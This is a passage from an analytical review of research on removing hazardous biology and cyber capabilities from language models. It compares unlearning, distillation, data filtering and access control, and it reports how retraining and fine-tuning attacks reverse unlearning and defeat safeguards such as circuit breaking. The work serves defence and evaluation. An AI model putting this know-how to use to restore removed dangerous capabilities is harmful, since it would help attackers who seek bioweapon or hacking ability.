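The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Developers mostly want to remove what a model learned in pretraining, so experiments that first insert the facts by fine-tuning probably make unlearning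 look more effective than it is.

A low recovery rate would not prove that a method had removed the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that if the method hid each fact separately, with no shared weight like g, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest.

### Larger models and ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues ran the largest recent test, comparing their REX method with nine others on three mixture-of-experts models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of general instructions that excluded the life sciences. The table shows percent accuracy on the hazardous questions. The last column shows the share of the original drop in accuracy that remained after fine-tuning.

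| Model and subject | Method | Original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Drop that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, biology | RMU | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | RMU | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 36% |
| Gemma 4, biology | Gradient difference | 78.9 | 28.6 | 77.4 | 3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | RMU | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 33% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | RMU | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 63% |

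On Gemma 4, RMU and gradient difference appeared equally effective at removing biology capability immediately after unlearning, but one method later lost nearly all of its effect and the other lost about two-thirds. Cybersecurity capability returned less, for reasons that are unclear.

The best evidence on MaxEnt comes from Roland and colleagues' test on children's stories. Retraining raised MaxEnt's compute ratio on the removed topics to 0.98, far above the filtered models' 0.87. They had tuned MaxEnt separately for every combination of topics, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the failure. Retraining also reversed most of MaxEnt's effect in their 800-million-parameter models, which were trained on virology and other real subjects.

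### Why the changes are easy to reverse

The closest counterpart to the shared weight g in a real model is a set of directions in its activity. A layer's activity after each token is a long list of numbers, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which these lists vary most from token to token. The first few directions, called principal components, account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

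Xiao and colleagues tracked an eight-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, through unlearning and retraining. Unlearning mostly changed the activity along the top components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along the minor components were much more likely to last. In a simplified linear analysis, they derive how much of a change retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

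σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose T is large enough to reverse 95% of the change along one component. Along another component with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses only 3%.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, examined what the components represent in text on hazardous biology. The top ones corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to everyday words such as "the", while the minor ones responded to particular strains and laboratory techniques. The top 50 components also accounted for 36% of the variation in ordinary biology text, so changing them badly damages knowledge a developer wants to keep. When Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker's retraining, it changed the weights along much the same components as four standard unlearning methods had, so it could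 directly reverse the unlearning.

### Two methods that survive retraining

Both groups used these findings to design methods that avoid the top components, and their results are the best evidence that knowledge can be removed from a finished model.

The strongest combination in Xiao and colleagues' study is MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU (the bottom row of the table in the first section). It lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.0% to 22.8%, and retraining on four-fifths of the facts raised accuracy on the rest only to 26.4%, about the level of guessing. General knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. With plain RMU, accuracy on hazardous biology rebounded from 26.7% to 49.8% in the same test, and general knowledge fell to 45.5%.

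The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. MCU removes the top components from the loss, so by Xiao and colleagues' account it should help a great deal on its own. But adding it to plain MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after retraining only from 58.8% to 57.5%. CIR, which removes the top components from the weight updates, lowered it to 29.7%, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it further to 26.4%. Where the weights change seems to matter much more than which activity the loss penalises.

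RepSelect likewise filters the weight updates. It computes the weight change that would make the hazardous text less likely, finds the 512 most prominent directions in that change, and shrinks the more prominent ones more. A direction ten times as prominent as the weakest of the 512 keeps only a hundredth of its update. The method then changes the weights only once. Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs lowered the scores further before retraining but held up worse afterwards, so a developer who judged the runs by their immediate results would pick the wrong one.

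They tested the method on 189 facts about hazardous biology. After unlearning, they retrained Llama 3.1 on half of the facts and tested it on the other half. The average probability per token of the correct answer was 0.160 in the original model, 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after retraining. An attacker who knew how the method worked and tried to exploit it reached 0.023, less than one who simply retrained. Scores on general knowledge stayed within 1–2% of the original.

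Sondej and colleagues report that RepSelect's reduction after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five standard methods. But every method had to stay within a strict limit on how much it disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text. Under that limit RMU had almost no effect, leaving the probability at 0.159 even before retraining. The comparison shows that RepSelect is far more selective, but it is weak evidence about how well the effects of a stronger application of RMU would survive retraining. Other studies have answered that question.

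These results refute the claim that nobody can durably remove a fact from a trained model, but they fall well short of showing that a capability can be removed. In both studies, the forget set contained every fact the researchers later tested. A developer worried about virology can't list everything a weapon maker might find useful, and neither study shows that unlearning listed facts also removes unlisted ones. Neither method was among the nine that Jin and colleagues tested with 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

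RepSelect was also much less effective at removing tendencies than facts. Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Llama 3.1's tendency to describe cruelty to animals, and the probability of such answers was 0.156 before unlearning, 0.128 after unlearning and 0.178 after retraining. They put the lasting reduction at 13% per token and argue that this compounds over a long answer, since 0.87^50 is about 0.001. That calculation applies to one exact 50-token answer, but a model can describe the same cruelty in many other words.

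### Moving the behaviour into a new network

A developer can also use distillation instead of trying to clean the old weights. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that when the teacher has already undergone unlearning, the student resists relearning the removed capability much better than the teacher does.

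They began with an experiment that explains why. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two gave nearly identical probabilities. Judged by outputs alone, this is as good as unlearning can look. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

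Two models can behave alike but store different knowledge, and no test of behaviour alone would show the difference. In the 1,000-fact network, the teacher's outputs show that g × k is zero for every fact. The teacher reaches zero by lowering g, which leaves all its facts in place. A student that starts without the facts already matches those outputs, and training on them gives it no way to learn the facts.

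In practice a developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues used models they had treated with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU as teachers. Distillation made all three treatments much harder to reverse, and some students resisted relearning nearly as well as a filtered model. It worked less well when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher solved 62% of the wanted problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU student was less resistant.

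The main drawback is the cost, because the developer has to train a whole model again. Lee and colleagues reduce it with a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers its wanted abilities. An α of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and an α of 1 with β at 1 replaces them entirely. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute needed to train one. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the training data, an advantage over filtering when the rest is unlabelled. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

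The evidence on realistic hazardous knowledge is weaker. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may well be right, but nobody will know whether the success with Korean carries over to virology until someone runs the distillation for longer.

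Roland and colleagues cite this work as evidence that removing a learned capability is difficult, and Sondej and colleagues present RepSelect as a reply to it. The two results are compatible, because RepSelect restricts which weight changes are allowed, and Lee and colleagues did not test that. They showed that training a model to produce the right outputs doesn't guarantee removal, however well the outputs match. Distillation gives little support to the idea that finished models contain removable parts, because it discards the old weights.

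### Finding a capability and removing it

These results can be reconciled with Han and colleagues' ablations, in which disabling 0.1% of a large model's neurons cut accuracy by a quarter on related tasks and hardly affected others. The drop in accuracy shows that the model was using those neurons, but the knowledge could also be somewhere else, so deleting them might not remove it.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on a model in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it a set of random birthdays, so everything it learned went into the first half. Then they froze the first half and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, even though the weights that stored the birthdays had not changed. A fall in accuracy after changing some layers therefore doesn't show that those layers stored the knowledge.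 Retraining on some of the birthdays soon raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

Jin and colleagues' results with removable experts also show that locating a capability in a large model isn't enough to remove it. The experts did hold something specific to hazardous biology, but deleting them from Intern-S2 only lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, leaving about 72% of the model's margin above guessing.

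Restoring deleted experts can also mislead us about where knowledge is stored. In Qwen3.5, restoring them after the RMU clean-up raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that those experts store the knowledge. But before the clean-up, the model still scored 62.9% without them. Much of the rise could therefore come from knowledge in the remaining weights that RMU had suppressed and the restored experts made usable again.

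A model may also store one fact in several places. Sondej and colleagues calculated how a small model's weights would have to change for it to unlearn, in English, that Paris is the capital of France. This change overlapped by 84% with the change for unlearning another country's capital, but by only about 50% with the change for the same fact in German or Spanish, and by much less in Russian. Unlearning the fact in English could therefore damage the model's knowledge of Madrid and still leave it able to name the French capital in Russian.

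Their analysis of components suggests why searching for the most important neurons may not be enough. The model's strongest activity on hazardous text mostly represents viruses in general, while the specific knowledge is spread thinly over many weak directions, each of which may involve thousands of neurons. If that is typical, hazardous knowledge can be separable without being a module, so a developer could remove it with a carefully filtered change to the weights but not by deleting a group of neurons. Neither prediction at the start of this section allows for this possibility.

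### An experiment that would decide it

A good experiment would begin with two models of the same design, one trained on a full dataset and the other on the same data without the text on a chosen subject. That text would include several thousand invented facts with random answers, so that nobody could work them out from general knowledge. Inserting these facts during pretraining would avoid the problem with the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study.

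The researchers would then try to remove the subject from copies of the full model. In one copy, they would delete the neurons that Han and colleagues' method identifies. On the others, they would use RMU, MaxEnt, RepSelect and distillation. Each method's forget set would contain only half of the invented facts, because a real developer can't list everything. All the copies would have to do equally well on neighbouring subjects. The researchers would then retrain every copy and the filtered model on increasing amounts of text about the subject, and test them on invented facts that were in neither the forget set nor the retraining text. They would also teach each copy an unrelated subject, since a damaged model may resist relearning only because it is slow to learn anything.

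If the copy with deleted neurons did no better on those facts than the filtered model, however much it was retrained, varied text would have produced a module that a developer can remove. If only RepSelect achieved this, the knowledge would be separable but not gathered in one place. If every copy except the distilled one recovered the facts, developers would have to build the separation in or train a new network. Roland and colleagues have already trained filtered models with up to 5 billion parameters, so a large laboratory could afford the experiment.

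It would settle the question more firmly for facts than for skills. Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent items, so practising one part of it helps with the rest. For a skill, the researchers could only compare how quickly each copy and the filtered model improve with practice.

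## How much do dangerous capabilities share with useful ones?

Any method of removing a dangerous capability has to spare the knowledge people want the model to keep. Two capabilities are entangled if they depend on the same internal parts, so that removing one damages the other. Some entanglement may come from how a network learns, in which case a better training method could prevent it, but some may come from the subject itself. Hazardous virology always involves ordinary biology, so Dorrell and colleagues' theorem predicts that a network will mix the two, and no training method will change that.

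Data filtering is the best available test of how much dangerous capabilities share with useful ones, because a model that never saw the hazardous text can't have mixed it into its other knowledge. If the filtered model can still do something dangerous, the remaining text must have taught it how. If it is worse at something useful, that ability depended on text the filter removed. But a poor filter can also produce both results, by missing hazardous pages and discarding harmless ones.

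A dangerous capability can be removable even when it shares most of its knowledge with useful ones. Suppose a hazardous project requires ten pieces of knowledge, and ordinary biology text contains seven of them. Filtering can remove only the other three, but that is enough if the model can't work them out. The amount of shared knowledge therefore matters less than how hard the rest is to reconstruct.

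### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. To find this text, they first compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two. On a labelled test set, this method flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

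Precision on ordinary web pages was probably much lower. The list flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. When a trained classifier rejected only the flagged documents it considered more likely than not to be relevant, it rejected about one in nine of them, or 0.9% of all documents. Even a filter that combined the list with a classifier set to be cautious discarded a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article on a cancelled basketball tournament.

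The strong filter removed everything the list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion, which contained more science, it removed only what the classifier also rejected. The table shows percentages of correct answers, and guessing scores 25 in every column. In the second column, the prompt left out the answer options, and the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

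| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the original margin above guessing when the options were shown. Some of that remaining margin probably reflects test-taking skill rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. They also found that fine-tuning filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores, which suggests familiarity with the vocabulary helps. But knowledge of ordinary biology may also let a model rule out some wrong answers, and no filter that spares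 ordinary biology can prevent that.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers, more than ten times as much retraining as the post-hoc safeguards in the comparison withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands, so the main obstacle may be getting good training data. The benchmark questions and their accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to create.

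Filtering seems to remove little useful knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and 0.1 with the weak one, and scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension mostly stayed the same or improved. However, MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 20-point fall in one of them would lower an average across subjects by only about a third of a point. O'Brien and colleagues also tested useful biology separately, but they left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous questions. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the useful knowledge most likely to be entangled with dangerous knowledge.

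### Filtering single tokens

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, and a document-level filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Keeping them is risky because models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English web pages. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject the model should still learn.

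To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often describe in words. They chose 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600 features, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". They trained a small classifier that needed little compute on these labels and ran it over the training text.

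They used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the input. The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters.

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The 7,000 figure probably overstates the difference in knowledge, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability even where predicting them takes little medical knowledge. Exams are a fairer comparison, and both kinds of filtering brought scores on two sets of medical questions close to guessing. Token filtering also made the models'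 written answers to health questions 10 to 20 times less correct. For example, one answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology and did not noticeably reduce knowledge of other sciences or the humanities. This is a stricter test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because biology is so closely related to medicine. Rathi and Radford also varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering. The difference must arise because document filtering is less precise, since the two subjects share the same amount of knowledge whichever filter a developer uses. Classification errors may also cause some of the remaining damage, so even the token-filtering results probably overstate how much the two subjects overlap.

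Filtered models were also harder to retrain than unlearned ones, though how much harder varied widely with the filtering method. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

One weakness of both studies is that their classifiers flag text about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this is only a proxy for text that makes the model better at the unwanted tasks, which is what a developer wants to remove. A page on another subject may also improve the model at those tasks, but the classifiers aren't designed to flag it.

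### When skills build on one another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give an extreme example of learning one task from text about others. They wanted to know whether a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone, so they invented a puzzle in which some tasks are combinations of others.

Each puzzle contains 64 digits, each 0 or 1, and four more digits that indicate which task to do. Each of the four simple tasks depends on its own fixed set of four digits, which the network has to discover. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those four digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The combined task applies the same rule to all 16 digits.

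The combined task is extremely hard to learn directly. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing. But the task is easy for a network that can already do the simple tasks, because it only has to check whether the total of their answers is odd. If the answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total is 3, which is odd, so the combined answer is 1.

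When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed at most 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within the same limit. The successful networks had two hidden layers. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 learned the combined task, and much more slowly. This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines their answers.

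Suppose the combined task is hazardous and the four simple tasks are useful. If a developer filters out every example of the combined task, the network still has all four simple skills, so anyone who retrains it on the combined task has to teach it only the last step. To make the combined task hard to learn, the developer would have to remove the useful simple skills too. Michaud and colleagues did not run this version of the experiment, but this outcome follows fairly directly from their explanation.

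This entanglement comes from the subject matter rather than from two skills sharing neurons by accident. Removal methods are normally judged against a model that never saw the hazardous examples. Here that model would itself learn the skill quickly, so a method could match it perfectly and still give little protection. However, someone with only examples of the hazardous skill could not train a small specialist network from scratch and would need to start from a general model.

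Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle fairly contrived, and many real skills do give partial credit. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can depend on broad training, but not how many hazardous skills do.

### Entanglement without a shared subject

The same study also provides evidence that training can entangle skills that don't need to share anything. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of these puzzles, each with three simple tasks and one combined task. The families used different digits, so finding the right digits for one didn't help with the other.

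They then tried to remove the second combined task while keeping the first. They pruned the network by deleting the neurons that mattered least to the first task, then briefly retrained it on that task. Even after deleting as many neurons as they could while preserving the first task, they could often still recover some performance on the second. The result depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second task completely.

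To fix this, they trained the network further on the first combined task with a penalty called group lasso:

penalty = λ × Σ √(Σ w²)

The inner sum runs over the weights into and out of a neuron, and the outer sum runs over neurons. The penalty works like the L1 penalty described earlier, but on whole neurons instead of single weights, so it tends to push all the weights of some neurons to zero. After this training, the second task did not come back no matter how many neurons they deleted. So the two tasks were separable, but ordinary training had not separated them. However, this method keeps one task and doesn't try to preserve anything else. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability has to keep everything else that is useful, which is harder to list than a single task.

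Skills were no easier to locate in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues tried to cut the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 down to a specialist in the programming language Python. After they had retrained the model for a while, deleting the neurons that seemed least important to Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random. Han and colleagues found small groups of neurons that mattered to particular domains, but they did not retrain their models after disabling those neurons, and retraining may move a skill onto whichever neurons are left.

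This evidence is limited. Michaud and colleagues ranked neurons using an estimate that agreed only moderately with the effect of actually deleting them, and they did not measure what the pruned models had lost outside Python. Their main practical finding was that pruning a general model produces a small specialist more efficiently than training one from scratch or distilling one. They found the same with a network that only had to recognise even digits. Such a specialist might be safer if it lost its other skills, but we can't assume that it did.

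### Less hacking material in a coding model

Computer hacking, for example, builds on useful skills. A person who can read unfamiliar code, find a flaw and write a program to test it can use those skills to repair the software or to attack it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the use of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in attacks. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Moonshot AI's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, with major advances in coding.

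Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning environments, but kept general coding skills. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's announcement a frank account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

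*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the removal look more effective, but the model still succeeded more than twice as often as Kimi K3.

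The skill may come mostly from general coding ability, but this case is not a clean test of filtering. Maier says the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may have learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot removed anything, and a model trained from scratch on filtered text might have scored much lower.

Even so, knowledge in the base model can't explain the rise from 33% to 81%, because Kimi K3 had the same base. If Moonshot's removal was thorough, most of the rise came from training on other things, such as ordinary programming and long, multi-step tasks. This training may have made the model better at using what it already knew about hacking, or at working out what it didn't know. Either way, Moonshot could hardly have prevented this improvement without making the model worse at coding.

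### Facts, skills and reasoning

"Capability" can cover factual knowledge (such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment), procedural skill (such as finding a flaw in a program), and general reasoning (such as drawing a conclusion from a page of text). Separating these makes the contrast between hazardous biology and hacking easier to understand.

Separation works fairly well for factual knowledge. A specific fact usually appears in a small share of documents, and a model can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. Both filtering studies removed such knowledge with little measured loss in other subjects, and GRAM did nearly as well as filtering. It is less clear how well separation works for facts that both hazardous and useful work need.

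O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works because such knowledge is precise. They tested another group's models, trained without toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests and easier to manipulate with a series of examples in the prompt. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime don't depend on particular facts, so removing documents doesn't remove anything essential to them.

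Researchers have separated procedural skills only in small models, and only when the skills were easy to define. Lee and colleagues' distilled networks, for instance, lost multiplication and division but kept other arithmetic. Nobody has shown this for a hazardous skill in a large model, and the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it will be difficult where ordinary work trains the same skill. The usual tests don't help much, because they measure knowledge more than skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that their questions test facts related to biological risk, whereas a real project might also require using tools and interpreting images. A model's score could therefore understate or overstate how well it can guide someone through laboratory work.

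No study has lastingly separated general reasoning about hazardous subjects from general reasoning about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. Their filtered models did well on these questions when given the relevant abstract, so they could still understand and use information that the filter had kept out of their weights. A post-hoc safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, made the models much worse at this. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

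This weakness matters most when hazardous information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find it with a search tool may not need the model. It is more worrying if a model can combine scattered harmless papers into hazardous information that none of them contains. Better reasoning makes that easier, and developers are working hard to improve reasoning.

### Controlling access instead

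A company that keeps its weights private can leave a dangerous capability in the model and restrict who can use it. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and described them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore did not create the difference by removing anything from the weights, so the two releases are not evidence that a company can separate these capabilities.

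Rathi and Radford instead suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, rather than starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper version that uses their models' ability to work with text in the prompt. A company could keep the dual-use knowledge in a database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users.

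Both proposals need a filter that separates hazardous text from useful text, so they work best for facts. Safeguards on a complete model don't require separation in the weights, but the company running the model still has to decide which requests to answer. It can at least consider who is asking and why, which a developer deleting knowledge from the weights can't do.
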